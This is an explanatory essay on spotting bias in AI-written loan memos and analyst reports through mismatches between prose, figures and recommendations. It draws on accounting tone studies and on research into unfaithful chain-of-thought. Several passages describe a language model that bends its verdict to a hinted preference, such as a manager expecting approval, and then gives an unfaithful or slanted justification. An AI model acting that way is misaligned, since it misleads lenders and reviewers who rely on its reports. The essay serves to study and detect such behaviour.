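# Mismatches between words, numbers and recommendations as a sign of bias in AI-generated analysis

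## What is compared, and what can a mismatch mean?

In an AI-generated analysis, a language model describes a subject, presents numbers about it and recommends what to do. Loan memos, equity research notes and policy briefs often take this form. The analysis has a narrative (the descriptions, explanations and tone of its prose), figures (its numbers and the computations behind them) and a verdict (the final recommendation, rating or conclusion). These three parts should agree, and a disagreement between any two of them is a mismatch. An internal check looks for mismatches using only the report itself.

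The idea that a mismatch might indicate bias comes from accounting research, which compares the tone of a company's disclosures with its reported results. Researchers treat abnormal tone, the part of the tone that the results do not predict, as a possible sign that managers are steering their readers. Applying this inference to a language model takes some care, because managers have bonuses and share prices as motives and a model has no obvious equivalent.

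Lending is a natural place to try the idea, because lenders already hand parts of the work to AI. Machado (2026), in *Technology is neutral, governance is not*, a speech on behalf of the European Central Bank's supervisors, put the share of large supervised banks that use AI in some form at more than 85%, though that covers fraud detection and customer support as well as anything resembling analysis. *Governing Generative AI Across Financial Institutions* (2026) lists narrower uses: language models can put a borrower's accounts into standard form, extract the conditions of a loan, compare the borrower with its peers and draft the credit memorandum. S&P Global (2026) sells a tool that produces first drafts of such memos. In Anthropic's *Agents for financial services*, an announcement from May 2026, the company describes its Claude models editing credit memos in Word, with people reviewing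 the work before anyone acts on it. Those reviewers have reason to want a quick check. According to Randall (2026), in *Most finance firms have sent clients an AI-generated error*, more than six in ten financial services professionals believe that an AI-generated error has reached a client. (The headline states as fact what the respondents only believed.)

### One loan memo

Suppose a language model writes a memo about a fictitious company that wants a loan. The lender caps debt at 3.5 times EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization), a rough measure of the cash a business generates.

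| Part | Contents of the memo |
|---|---|
| Narrative | "Strong momentum" |
| Figures | Revenue up from $200m to $206m (3%); operating margin down from 12% to 9%; debt $105m; EBITDA $25m; debt-to-EBITDA ratio 4.2, against a ceiling of 3.5 |
| Verdict | Approve |

The first comparison is between the narrative and the figures. Most readers would call these a mismatch, because the memo speaks of "momentum" when revenue grew a modest 3% and the two margins imply that operating profit fell by nearly a quarter, from $24m to about $18.5m. But "momentum" is vague, and some readers would disagree because it could refer to sales, which did grow.

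The mismatch between the numbers and the recommendation is clearer, because it doesn't depend on how anyone interprets an adjective. With EBITDA of $25m, the company can have at most $87.5m of debt under the ceiling, and it has $17.5m more than that. The only open question is whether the lender's policy permits exceptions.

In the memo as it stands, the narrative and verdict agree, so a hurried reader who skips the numbers notices nothing wrong. If the verdict were changed to "decline" and the prose left alone, the verdict would match the figures but clash with the narrative, which describes a borrower with strong momentum. When a reader scores each of the three parts as simply favourable or unfavourable, either all three agree or one differs from the other two, which creates two mismatches. An internal check can identify the part that differs, but that part need not be the faulty one. In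 the original memo, the figures differ from the other two parts, and the figures are probably right. Real reports seldom reduce to a single score per part, because a narrative can be positive about sales in one paragraph and negative about debt in the next.

### Four routes to the same memo

The memo alone doesn't show what caused the mismatch. The most ordinary explanation is error. The model may have carried "strong momentum" over from last year's memo, or misread the ceiling as 4.5. *Governing Generative AI Across Financial Institutions* describes language models that support lending without serving as the credit-scoring model. In that arrangement, the words and the score come from different systems and can be inconsistent. Plain error has no preferred direction, so it would put gloomy prose on a healthy borrower about as often as upbeat prose on a weak one.

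The recommendation may also have a legitimate basis that the memo leaves out. Perhaps the borrower is about to sell a warehouse and repay $20m of debt, which would bring the ratio down to 3.4. A credit officer who knew about the sale might approve the loan too. In that case the judgement was sound, but a reviewer should still send the memo back because the next reader needs to know about the sale.

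A third possibility is unfaithful reasoning, where the stated reasoning does not reflect what produced the answer. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation, and warns that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when a judge relies on it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that has to find the perimeter of a triangle with sides of 5, 12 and 13 cm, with a false hint in the prompt that these add up to 32. The model may copy 32 into its last step and never mention the hint. In the loan case, the request might include a line saying that the relationship manager expects approval. If that line produced the verdict but the memo gives momentum as the reason, the stated reasoning is unfaithful.

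*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) draws the same idea as a diagram. The prompt affects the answer through the written reasoning if that reasoning is faithful, whereas a direct path from prompt to answer bypasses it if it is unfaithful. In the paper's statistical version, an observer who has the written reasoning should be able to infer almost nothing more about the answer from the prompt (the conditional mutual information between prompt and answer, given the reasoning, is near zero). Passing this test shows that the reasoning could determine the answer, but not that the model used it.

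The remaining explanation is motivated reasoning, a term from psychology. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, a review of experiments on people, Kunda (1990) defined motivation as any wish or preference about the outcome of a reasoning task. People may want an accurate answer, whatever it turns out to be, or they may want a particular one. In Kunda's account, wanting a particular answer affects which memories and rules people use. They still try to build a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and they draw the conclusion they want only if they can find the evidence to support it. For example, a student who hopes to do well may recall past successes more readily than failures and believe the resulting self-assessment is objective.

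Motivated reasoning means stressing the evidence that supports a preferred conclusion and playing down the rest. In the loan memo, approval would be decided in advance. The opening sentence would describe the 3% growth as "momentum", and the debt ratio would appear in a table without comment.

Psychologists argued for years over whether such cases need a motive. According to Kunda, critics in the 1970s argued that people might reach self-serving conclusions merely because those conclusions seemed more likely given what they already believed. The objection has some force for models too. A model trained on upbeat memos could write "strong momentum" simply because the phrase is common in memos, and the text would look the same as if the model favoured approval.

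### Slanted reasoning, faithfully recorded

*The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (Howe and Carroll, 2025), a study that trained a small model towards answers its later instructions forbade, calls motivated and unfaithful reasoning "orthogonal", meaning that either can occur without the other. The two are easy to confuse because both sound like a kind of dishonesty.

A reasoning trace, also called the chain of thought, is the step-by-step text a model writes before its answer. Suppose that before writing the loan memo, the model wrote roughly that the client wants a yes and the debt ratio breaks the ceiling, so the memo should lead with sales growth and treat the ceiling as guidance. This trace would be faithful if it accurately recorded what produced the verdict, even though the reasoning is slanted.

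A mismatch can also arise without a motive. Barez and colleagues describe work by Lindsey and colleagues on how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The researchers found that it used a rough lookup (something near 36 plus something near 60) alongside more exact addition. When asked how it got the answer, the model wrongly described carrying digits, although nobody has a stake in the sum being 95.

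Researchers do not yet use these terms consistently. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, give a model the same multiple-choice question with and without a hint, and call the reasoning motivated whenever the answer changes to the hinted option. Their detection tests keep only cases where the trace does not mention the hint. Motivated reasoning in those cases is also unfaithful, so the tests don't capture Howe and Carroll's distinction. Mirtaheri and Belkin also add a useful category, "aligned", for a model that picks the hinted option and would have picked it anyway. The trace alone may not show whether a case is motivated or aligned. Likewise, a model that recommends approval in a memo after a nudge from the relationship manager might have recommended it without the nudge.

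### The trace and the finished report

*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) represents a reasoning model's output as *T, A = M(x, C)*, where the model *M* takes a prompt *x* and a context *C* and produces a reasoning trace *T* and an answer *A*. The loan memo's narrative, figures and verdict are all part of *A*, so an internal check on the memo compares parts of *A* with each other and doesn't examine *T*.

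If the warehouse sale appears in the trace but not in the memo, the reasoning was complete and only the write-up was incomplete. If the sale is missing from the trace too, even though it led to the verdict, the trace fails one of the conditions that Barez and colleagues set for faithfulness, which is that it disclose every critical cause. Reasoning that leaves out a good reason can therefore be unfaithful without being biased.

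Their other conditions are that each step should matter, so that reversing it changes the answer, that the conclusion should depend on the steps, and that the reasoning should be sound. They write that soundness is not strictly required, because a model can itself reason incorrectly, but then call all four conditions jointly necessary. For checking reports, it is more useful not to require soundness. Otherwise every misread ceiling would count as unfaithful reasoning, and we could not distinguish a mistake from a misleading account.

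An inconsistent memo can still be a faithful account of the model's reasoning. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that self-consistency is necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness, but they mean a different kind of consistency. The tests they discuss mostly edit a model's input or its trace and check whether the answer and explanation still fit together. The memo is inconsistent because its parts disagree in content, which can happen when a model gets confused about a ceiling and accurately reports its confused reasoning.

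Other researchers nearly settle the question by definition. Wang and colleagues cite a scheme that counts a case as faithful if and only if the trace and the answer are both correct or both incorrect. Under this scheme, a trace that handles the debt ratio correctly but ends in a wrong "approve" is unfaithful, whatever caused the error. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for judging individual traces, instructs the judging model to accept a trace that truthfully represents "flawed but genuine" reasoning, but also lists logical inconsistencies and abrupt jumps among the signs of unfaithfulness.

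Agreement also proves little. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) notes that even a consistent chain of steps could be an explanation composed after the fact. When an inconsistency does expose unfaithful reasoning, the answer may still be right. Barez and colleagues tabulate three kinds of failure and list only one, the silent correction, as detectable by reading the text. For example, a trace computes a triangle's longest side as 16, and a later step uses the true value, 13.

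### Hits, false alarms and two separate questions

A mismatch check has a hit rate, the share of biased reports it flags, and a false alarm rate, the share of unbiased reports it flags. Anyone using the check needs to know both, since a check that flags every report has a hit rate of 100%. Loosening the threshold, such as by flagging any positive adjective near a falling margin, tends to raise both rates. Mirtaheri and Belkin compare their detectors by AUC, the area under the curve that plots hit rate against false alarm rate as the threshold changes. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

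These rates depend both on whether the checker finds real mismatches and on whether real mismatches indicate bias. Suppose 200 of 2,000 memos are biased. Half of the biased memos contain a mismatch, and so do a fifth of the unbiased ones, because of plain errors and unstated reasons. A checker that detects mismatches perfectly would flag 100 biased memos and 360 unbiased ones. Its hit rate for bias would be 50%, its false alarm rate would be 20%, and about 22% of the memos it flagged would be biased.

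A less accurate checker, which catches 90% of real mismatches and wrongly reports one in 5% of consistent memos, flags 95 biased memos and 396 unbiased ones, so about 19% of its flags land on biased memos. Perfecting the checker would raise that share only to 22%, because mismatches in this example are just two and a half times as common in biased memos as in sound ones, and biased memos are rare to begin with. A flag multiplies the prior odds of bias by the share of biased memos flagged divided by the share of unbiased memos flagged. If the two shares are equal, a flag carries no information about bias, however accurately the checker detects mismatches.

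The two questions also need different evidence. An accountant with the memo and the lender's policy can determine whether 4.2 exceeds the ceiling. Determining whether the memo is biased requires knowing how the model arrived at it, or at least what it would have written if nobody had hinted at the answer.

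## What does a disclosure's tone reveal when it departs from the figures?

Accounting researchers estimate the tone that a company's results would normally produce, then study how the actual tone differs from it. They rely on an estimate because they cannot see how the same press release would have read if the chief executive had owned no shares. Their work covers only one of the loan memo's comparisons, narrative against figures, because company disclosures seldom end in a recommendation.

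### Turning tone into a number

The usual measure takes the number of positive words in a document, subtracts the number of negative ones and divides by the total:

*tone = (positive words − negative words) / all words*

A 600-word memo with 15 positive words and 9 negative ones has a tone of (15 − 9)/600, or 1%. It is hard to decide which words to count as positive or negative.

Many early studies of tone took their word lists from the Harvard Psychosociological Dictionary. Loughran and McDonald (2011), in *When Is a Liability Not a Liability*, applied its negative list to 50,115 annual reports (10-Ks) that US companies filed between 1994 and 2008. Of the negative words it counted, 73.8% were words that are not usually negative in finance, such as "tax", "cost", "board", "liability" and "vice" (often from "vice-president"). Most of these errors only add noise. Words like "mine", "cancer"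 and "crude" do more harm because they identify industries, so a mining company would score as negative even in a good year.

Loughran and McDonald compiled their own list of 2,337 negative words, including some that the Harvard list lacks, such as "felony", "litigation" and "misstatement". They sorted companies into five groups by the share of negative words in their filings. That share was clearly related to share price returns around the filing date when they used the new list, but not when they used the Harvard list. The two lists performed similarly once common words received less weight, which suggests that a few very frequent words caused much of the Harvard list's weaker performance.

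Positive words are harder to use as a measure of tone, because companies often deliver bad news by negating them ("did not benefit"). *Tone Management* (Huang, Teoh and Zhang, 2014), which introduced abnormal tone, counts a positive word as negative if "not" or a similar word comes immediately before it. *Tips and Tells from Managers* (Druz, Wagner and Zeckhauser, 2015) drops a positive word from the count if such a word appears anywhere in the three words before it. Only the three-word search would catch "did not fully benefit".

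Word lists also go out of date. According to *The Effects of Sentiment Evolution in Financial Texts*, Loughran and McDonald's negative words have become less negative in annual reports over time, and companies that write with machine readers in mind may avoid them. García, Hu and Rohrer (2022), in *The colour of finance words*, built new lists from how share prices reacted to particular words, and these lists predicted price movements better than Loughran and McDonald's.

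### The tone that results predict

Huang and colleagues collected annual earnings press releases from US-listed companies between 1997 and 2007, which gave them 14,475 company-years. For each year they ran a regression of tone on 13 variables that investors could already see:

*tone = α + β₁(earnings) + β₂(loss) + β₃(change in earnings) + β₄(forecast error) + β₅(analysts' forecast) + β₆(stock return) + β₇(book-to-market) + β₈(return volatility) + β₉(earnings volatility) + β₁₀(size) + β₁₁(age) + β₁₂(business segments) + β₁₃(geographic segments) + ε*

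Earnings, the loss indicator, the change in earnings and the error in analysts' forecasts represent current performance. The forecast for next year, the stock return and the ratio of book value to market value represent what investors expect. The two volatility measures represent risk, and the numbers of segments represent complexity. A company's normal tone is the tone the equation predicts for it, and its abnormal tone is the residual ε, the actual tone minus the predicted tone.

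The 13 variables explained only 4.41% of the variation in tone (adjusted R²). Abnormal tone, the residual, therefore varied almost as much as tone itself, with a standard deviation of 0.68 percentage points against 0.71. It contains any spin, but also the effects of the manager's private knowledge, the drafter's habits and errors from the word list.

*Discretionary Tone, Annual Earnings and Market Returns* (Rahman, 2019) applied the same regression to short trading updates by UK companies, and a reader can use its coefficients to work out one residual by hand. Rahman read the updates and classified each clause as positive, negative or neutral. Tone is the number of positive clauses minus the number of negative clauses, divided by the sum of the two, so it runs from −1 to 1. The average tone was 0.2555, which is also the expected tone for a company that is average on every variable, because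 a regression of this kind passes through the averages.

Now take a company that is average except for a poor year. It earns 2% of its assets, against an average of 9.75%, and its shares return −20%, against an average of 12.53%. The coefficient on earnings is 0.2437 and the coefficient on the stock return is 0.1129:

*expected tone = 0.2555 + 0.2437 × (0.02 − 0.0975) + 0.1129 × (−0.20 − 0.1253) = 0.20*

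Suppose a company's update on a poor year has nine positive clauses and three negative ones. Its tone is (9 − 3)/12 = 0.50. The expected tone is 0.20, so the abnormal tone is 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30. This is well within the ordinary range, since the standard deviation of abnormal tone in Rahman's sample was 0.42. The poor year lowered expected tone by less than 0.06, and part of that drop comes from an earnings coefficient that is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

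### What abnormal tone predicted

Huang and colleagues tested whether abnormal tone in a press release was related to what the company did next. In every test, they controlled for discretionary accruals, a common estimate of how far managers have adjusted reported profit. The table gives the change in each outcome when abnormal tone is one standard deviation higher.

| Outcome | Change |
|---|---|
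| Earnings one, two and three years later (% of assets) | −0.20, −0.27, −0.41 |
| Operating cash flow one, two and three years later (% of assets) | −0.24, −0.42, −0.39 |
| Odds of just matching or beating last year's earnings | +9.2% |
| Odds of just meeting or beating analysts' forecasts | +7.3% |
| Odds of restating earnings because of irregularities within two and three years | +11.3%, +9.8% |

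The drop in earnings after three years is about 11% of the median company's earnings, though the two- and three-year estimates are significant only at the 10% level. Abnormal tone was also higher before large share issues and acquisitions, when managers benefit from a high share price. It was lower around large grants of stock options to the chief executive, who gains from a low price before a grant because options are often priced at the current market value. A consistently cheerful writing style couldn't easily explain why tone falls when executives benefit from a low share price.

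Investors seem to have believed the words at first. Huang and colleagues sorted releases into ten groups by abnormal tone and estimated the difference in returns between the top and bottom groups. The top group gained 0.59% more in the three days around the announcement. It then lost 2.12% relative to the bottom group over the next 60 trading days and 3.84% over roughly 120.

These are averages over thousands of releases, so a reader couldn't use them to identify a misleading one. About 13.1% of the companies just met or beat analysts' forecasts, and raising those odds by 7.3% gives about 14.0%. An unusually upbeat release should therefore barely change a reader's opinion about whether the company just met or beat forecasts.

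The results also depend on the word list. When Huang and colleagues switched to a shorter list by Henry (2008), abnormal tone was no longer significantly related to later earnings or cash flows. With a modified Harvard list, those relations held, but the share price effects were not significant. Huang and colleagues argue that even a null result counts against the idea that tone informs investors. That is fair, but pure noise would also produce a null result.

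### Spin or private information?

An unusually upbeat release can have an innocent explanation. Accounting rules keep some good news out of the figures, such as a large order the company hasn't yet filled, and a manager who knows about the order has reason to sound confident. The planned warehouse sale in the loan example is similar. Huang and colleagues used later results to test this explanation. If abnormally upbeat tone conveyed good news, later earnings should have been higher, but they were lower.

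Earlier studies had found that upbeat tone predicted higher earnings. Huang and colleagues attribute the disagreement partly to how those studies measured tone, which was either as a whole or as a change from the previous period. Both measures still reflect current results, and good results tend to persist. In Huang and colleagues' own data, normal tone predicted higher earnings a year later.

Other researchers have removed the normal part of tone and still found the rest informative, so that doesn't settle the dispute. Druz and colleagues studied the calls in which managers of S&P 500 companies discussed earnings with analysts between 2004 and 2012. They regressed the negativity of managers' words on recent performance and on a fixed effect for each chief executive, which removes that person's usual tone. The residual predicted later earnings in the direction of the words, and share prices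 did not reverse. Excessive negativity predicted disappointing earnings better than excessive positivity predicted good ones. Druz and colleagues distinguish "tips", which managers intend to convey, from "tells", which they reveal unintentionally. A live call offers more opportunity for tells than a press release, which investor relations staff draft and the chief executive approves.

Rahman's UK study suggests that timing matters too. It covers 1,032 interim management statements from 100 companies between 2008 and 2013. These were first- and third-quarter updates of a page or two, with few rules about content. In the third quarter, unusually positive tone went with higher earnings for that financial year, and a one-standard-deviation increase in abnormal tone corresponded to extra earnings of about 0.7% of assets. The study found no significant relation in the first quarter. Share prices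 rose with abnormal tone in both quarters, and neither rise reversed over the following 60 days.

Rahman's explanation is that managers know more by the third quarter and that the annual results will soon expose a false claim. Rahman's 2017 working paper, *The Information Content of Discretionary Tone in Interim Management Statements*, applies the same reasoning to the press releases in *Tone Management*, which appear early in a new financial year, when investors have little to check them against. Both studies could therefore be right. Huang and colleagues looked one to three years ahead, while a third-quarter statement comes only months before the results it describes. For the year after those results, Rahman's 2019 paper reports no significant relation between abnormal tone and earnings, although the working paper does report a significant relation between abnormal tone and cash flows.

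Positive tone in the UK data looks more like spin during the financial crisis of 2008 and 2009, when first-quarter statements with unusually many positive clauses came before lower earnings for the year. The estimate is fragile because it rests on only 184 statements, but it fits the idea that managers under pressure talk up their prospects while nobody can yet contradict them.

Profitable and loss-making companies may differ for a similar reason. In *Narrative Tone and Share Price Anticipation of Earnings*, Rahman and Alfred (2023) studied a sample of US companies and found that when annual reports were more positive in tone, current share prices anticipated future earnings better at profitable companies and worse at loss-making ones. They argue that a profitable company gains from being believed, while a loss-making one may gain from delay. They measured overall tone without isolating abnormal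 tone, so the result supports the incentive explanation only indirectly. They also cite a conflicting earlier UK study by Schleicher, Hussainey and Walker, which found that share prices anticipated earnings better when loss-making companies made more forward-looking statements about earnings, but found no such effect for profitable companies.

### Good results in modest words

In *Tone Concavity around Expected Earnings*, D'Augusta and DeAngelis (2020) found that tone becomes more positive as earnings rise towards expectations, then less positive as earnings rise beyond them. They call this pattern "tone concavity" and suggest that managers play down very good results so that investors won't expect even more next year. The pattern was weaker where managers had career concerns or the company's accounting was conservative, and it was unrelated to litigation risk.

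A check that flags only upbeat words beside weak figures would miss steering that undersells strong ones. The lending equivalent would be a memo that describes an excellent borrower as merely adequate.

Concavity also complicates one of the main results in *Tone Management*. If tone peaks where earnings roughly match expectations, a straight line through the data will tend to run below the actual tone near the peak. Companies that just meet their targets are near that peak, so they could show positive abnormal tone simply because Huang and colleagues fitted a straight line to a curve. The curve itself may still reflect managers' incentives, but this result is weaker evidence of hype than it first appears.

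### When managers adjust the profits as well

Managers have some discretion over reported profit because it includes accruals, which are amounts the company has recorded but not yet received or paid in cash. Researchers estimate the normal level of accruals from sales, property and similar items, and call the rest discretionary accruals. If managers use both words and accruals to mislead, discretionary accruals and the tone that the figures don't explain could rise together. But a manager who has already raised the profit figure may not need unusual words.

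The evidence doesn't clearly favour either possibility. Huang and colleagues found a statistically significant but tiny correlation of 0.02 between abnormal tone and discretionary accruals. Rahman found −0.06 in the UK statements. Variables correlated this weakly share less than half a percent of their variation, so we can infer little from either result about how a typical manager behaves.

Other studies report clearer links:

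- Abou-El-Sood and El-Sayed (2022), in *Abnormal disclosure tone, earnings management and earnings quality*, studied press releases from the Middle East and North Africa between 2014 and 2019. Abnormal tone was higher where discretionary accruals were higher, and companies with less abnormal tone had more persistent earnings. They found no corresponding result for how predictable earnings were or how closely share prices followed them.
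- Huang, Krishnan and Lin, in *Tone Analysis and Earnings Management*, found more positive words in releases from companies with high abnormal accruals, and from those that just met or beat their targets.
- *Tone of narrative disclosures and earnings management* (2024) reports that UK companies in the most extreme group, which it classes as manipulators, used fewer negative words. Tone had no significant relation to share price returns in that group.

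In a related study cited by Huang and colleagues, Frankel, Mayew and Sun found that calls at companies that missed analysts' forecasts by a penny were no more negative in tone than calls at companies that just met or beat them. Huang and colleagues suggest that managers find it harder to plan their tone in live conversation than in a written release.

### "Abnormal" compared with what?

Whether a company's tone counts as abnormal depends on which variables the researcher includes in the regression. In the loan example, a researcher who included the current debt ratio but not the warehouse sale would classify optimism about the sale as abnormal. If the researcher added the expected repayment, the same words would count as normal.

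Huang and colleagues deliberately left share issues and acquisitions out of the tone regression so that the residual would reflect those incentives. They acknowledge that expected performance is a debatable control, since it could either explain tone honestly or indicate a motive to manage it. When they added managers' own earnings forecasts, abnormal tone was no longer significantly related to later earnings. The sample also shrank by about 75%, so it isn't clear whether the forecasts explained the tone or the test lost power.

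The usual two-step method, in which researchers calculate a residual in one regression and then try to explain it in another, can also produce both false positives and false negatives. Chen, Hribar and Melessa (2018) showed this in *Incorrect Inferences When Using Residuals as Dependent Variables*, which examined studies that use the method. They also showed that the size of the error depends on how closely the explanatory variables are correlated.

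A simple case shows how. Suppose tone depends on an incentive *x* and on the company's results *z*:

*tone = βx + γz + e*

A researcher first regresses tone on the results, *z*, alone, then regresses the residual on the incentive, *x*, alone. If *x* and *z* have correlation *ρ*, the second regression in a large sample gives β(1 − *ρ*²) instead of the true effect of the incentive, β. At a correlation of 0.8, it recovers only 36% of that effect, because the first regression attributes the rest to the results. This could easily happen in lending, where relationship managers may push hardest for their weakest borrowers. Putting the incentive and the results into one regression avoids the problem in this case. With more variables, the error can go in either direction.

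The main tests in *Tone Management* instead use abnormal tone to predict later outcomes. Chen, Hribar and Melessa's *Standard Error Biases When Using Generated Regressors in Accounting Research* shows that treating an estimated variable, such as abnormal tone, as if it were observed can make results look more precise than they are. If the standard errors in *Tone Management* were too small, the estimates for earnings two and three years ahead, with t-statistics of about 1.7, would be among the first to lose significance.

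Comparing two texts about the same results avoids the need for a tone regression. In *Mixed Messages by Firms' Managers*, Tabatabaei (2025) compared press releases with conference calls about the same quarter and found that inconsistent tone predicted negative abnormal returns. Since both texts describe the same earnings, performance can't explain the difference in tone, although the two formats may call for different language.

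### From managers to language models

Researchers can learn about managers from abnormal tone because managers have more control over the words than the figures, and because researchers know when managers stand to gain. Accounting rules and auditors limit what a company can report as profit. The wording of a press release is freer, although securities law still requires it to be truthful. Huang and colleagues found slightly more positive than negative words in press releases, whereas Loughran and McDonald found the reverse in annual reports, where the rules are stricter and the risk of litigation is higher.

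Calculating abnormal tone also requires data from outside the document. Huang and colleagues took their financial data from databases and compared each release with about 1,300 others from the same year. The measure is therefore not strictly an internal check, and a reviewer with only a single loan memo cannot calculate it.

When one language model writes both the words and the figures, the constraint on the figures may disappear. That depends on provenance, the record of which computation or run produced each number. The $105m of debt in the loan memo presumably comes from the borrower's accounts, so anyone can check it. EBITDA leaves more room for judgement. If the model treats $5m of costs as one-off and adds them back, EBITDA rises from $25m to $30m and the debt ratio falls from 4.2 to 3.5. The new ratio permits approval and removes the most obvious mismatch in the memo. A company's managers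 can make similar adjustments, but an auditor reviews the accounts they publish.

The wording is still unconstrained, and a model has no personal fear of a lawsuit, but its tone may be only a habit. The chief executive fixed effects in Druz and colleagues' study suggest subtracting the tone that the same model usually adopts for borrowers with similar figures. A lender that has generated thousands of memos could estimate that usual tone. It would need a separate baseline for each model and set of instructions, and it should allow for a curved relationship between tone and figures, like the one D'Augusta and DeAngelis found.

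A known incentive is the hardest condition to meet in ordinary use. A model's instructions can supply one, such as the line saying that the relationship manager expects approval, and its training may have rewarded agreeable answers. Accounting researchers have to infer incentives from events such as share issues, but a tester can add or remove that line while keeping the borrower the same. Without a known incentive, a gap between tone and figures is much weaker evidence of motivated reasoning.

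The innocent explanation, private information, is also easier to investigate for a model than for a manager. A manager's private information may exist only in their head, but a model's extra information has to come from its instructions, the documents and tools it used, or its training. A reviewer can search the instructions and documents for any mention of the warehouse sale. If they contain no reason for optimism, private information is less likely to explain the upbeat tone, though the model may still have learned something about the borrower in training.

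## What do mismatches show in analysts' recommendations and research conclusions?

Unlike most company disclosures, an equity analyst's report includes a recommendation to buy, hold or sell. It typically also has several pages of prose, an earnings forecast and a target price, which is usually the analyst's estimate of the share price in 12 months. Many analysts work for investment banks, which earn fees when companies issue shares or bonds through them, so researchers know in advance which analysts have a reason to please which companies.

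### Two tongues

Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2014), in *Do Security Analysts Speak in Two Tongues?*, studied why analysts recommend shares too favourably. Some may issue a "buy" recommendation strategically, to encourage small investors to buy or to please a client's management. Others may issue the same recommendation sincerely, perhaps because companies tend to hire banks whose analysts already admire them.

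Malmendier and Shanthikumar distinguished sincere optimism from strategic distortion by comparing each analyst's recommendation and earnings forecast with those of other analysts covering the same company. Suppose most analysts rate a share "hold" and expect earnings of $1.05 per share. A sincere optimist would say "buy" and forecast perhaps $1.10. Optimism is a weaker explanation for an analyst who says "buy" but forecasts $1.00. Malmendier and Shanthikumar call this combination "speaking in two tongues".

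The pattern was common and related to conflicts of interest. Affiliated analysts, whose employers had underwritten the company's share issues, tended to give more favourable recommendations than other analysts but less optimistic forecasts. Malmendier and Shanthikumar attribute this to the two outputs having different readers. Small investors tend to act on the recommendation, while the company's managers like a low forecast because they can beat it. If they are right, the forecast may be slanted too, so the mismatch doesn't show that only the recommendation is biased.

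They also propose using the gap to detect incentives that outsiders can't observe. Li and Xing (2019), in *The cost of speaking in two tongues*, found that analysts who use the strategy make less accurate forecasts for the companies concerned but are more likely to keep their jobs or avoid demotion. However, the comparison can't identify a conflicted analyst who inflates both outputs, because that analyst looks the same as a sincere optimist.

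### When forecasts and recommendations move apart

Other researchers compare the direction of an analyst's revisions. If an analyst raises an earnings forecast and downgrades the share on the same day, the two revisions are inconsistent. *How Do Retail Investors Evaluate the Credibility of Directionally Inconsistent Analyst Revisions?* (Potsaid, Rupar and Venkataraman, 2023) cites inconsistency rates of about 33% for earnings forecasts and recommendations, 28% for target prices and recommendations, and 19% for target prices and earnings forecasts.

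Those rates come from *Seemingly inconsistent analyst revisions* (Iselin, Park and Van Buskirk, 2021), which found that accounting and economic factors explained most of these revisions. It found only limited evidence that investment banking conflicts played a role. Earlier studies had instead treated such revisions as low in quality or as signs of strategic bias.

The simplest innocent cause is a change in the share price. Suppose an analyst rates a $40 share "buy" because their target price is $50, an expected gain of 25%. If the price then rises to $48, the expected gain falls to about 4%, and the analyst can downgrade the share to "hold" without changing their view of the company. Lee (2014), in *Essays on Sell-Side Analysts*, examined 130,729 changes of recommendation between 1999 and 2012. In 30% of them, the analyst left the target price and 23 other financial estimates unchanged.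 Within this group, downgrades typically followed price rises and upgrades followed falls. Lee also excluded many changes from 2002, when brokers moved to a three-level rating scale and relabelled shares without changing their opinion.

An earnings forecast and a target price can also diverge for good reasons. If an analyst raises expected earnings from $2.00 to $2.10 per share, but investors now pay 18 times earnings instead of 20, the target falls from $40 to $37.80. Spending on research and advertising can also cause a divergence, because it reduces this year's profit but may raise later profits. In a 2017 draft of *Seemingly Inconsistent Analyst Revisions*, Iselin, Park and Van Buskirk found that target prices and earnings forecasts diverged more often at companies with high research and advertising spending or recent losses, and when the forecast covered a short period.

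The draft tests the innocent explanation by looking at investors, who have no banking client to please when they react to a company's results. If conflicts of interest caused the mismatches, investors' reactions should not show a similar pattern. But share prices were also more likely to move against the earnings news where the most analysts had issued inconsistent revisions, though the significance of this result depended on how the researchers grouped companies. However, inconsistent revisions were also more common after a company had recently issued debt or shares, as the conflict explanation predicts. *Inconsistencies in equity analyst revisions may have rational explanations* (Niccum, 2020) quotes Park, a former equity analyst, as accepting that such conflicts put pressure on analysts.

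It is less clear whether inconsistent reports are worse. Iselin and colleagues reported in their draft that inconsistent forecasts and target prices were more accurate than consistent ones, but the published version claims only that they were no less accurate. Byun and Roland (2021), in *Analyst bias and forecast consistency*, found that the answer depends on how researchers define inconsistency and on its direction. The size of the mismatch may also matter. *To Buy or Not to Buy?* advises caution when a recommendation comes with a large target-price change in the opposite direction.

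The innocent explanations don't overturn the two-tongues result, because the studies measure different things. Malmendier and Shanthikumar compare an analyst's recommendations and forecasts with those of other analysts and relate the gap to a known conflict of interest. A rise in the share price affects everyone who covers the company, so it can't easily explain why affiliated analysts in particular combine high recommendations with low forecasts. The later work does weaken the case for inferring a conflict from a single inconsistent revision.

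Reports can be biased even when their numbers and recommendations agree. Companies narrowly beat analysts' forecasts far more often than they narrowly miss them, and researchers have usually attributed this to managers adjusting reported profits. In *Are Analyst Forecast Errors Really Kinky?*, Barth, Landsman and colleagues attribute about 66% of the asymmetry to analysts. In their account, analysts revise earnings forecasts too little but move the target price and recommendation in the same direction as the forecast, so a check on direction alone would miss the bias. When the researchers removed the predictable part of this bias, the ratio of small beats to small misses fell from 2.43 to 1.49.

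Readers sometimes draw the wrong conclusions from a mismatch. Potsaid and colleagues asked people to act as prospective investors and assess an analyst covering a fictitious company. Inconsistent revisions made the analyst seem less competent whether or not the analyst's firm had financial ties to the company. But they reduced trust mainly in analysts without such ties, who had less reason to mislead. Participants seem to have already had doubts about the affiliated analysts.

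Even a researcher's example of a mismatch can be doubtful. Potsaid and colleagues describe a J.P. Morgan analyst who downgraded the lending marketplace LendingTree in July 2020 while moving the earnings estimate "upward" from $2.92 for 2020 to $4.61 for 2021. These estimates are for different years, so they don't show that the analyst raised either one.

### Prose that anticipates the next revision

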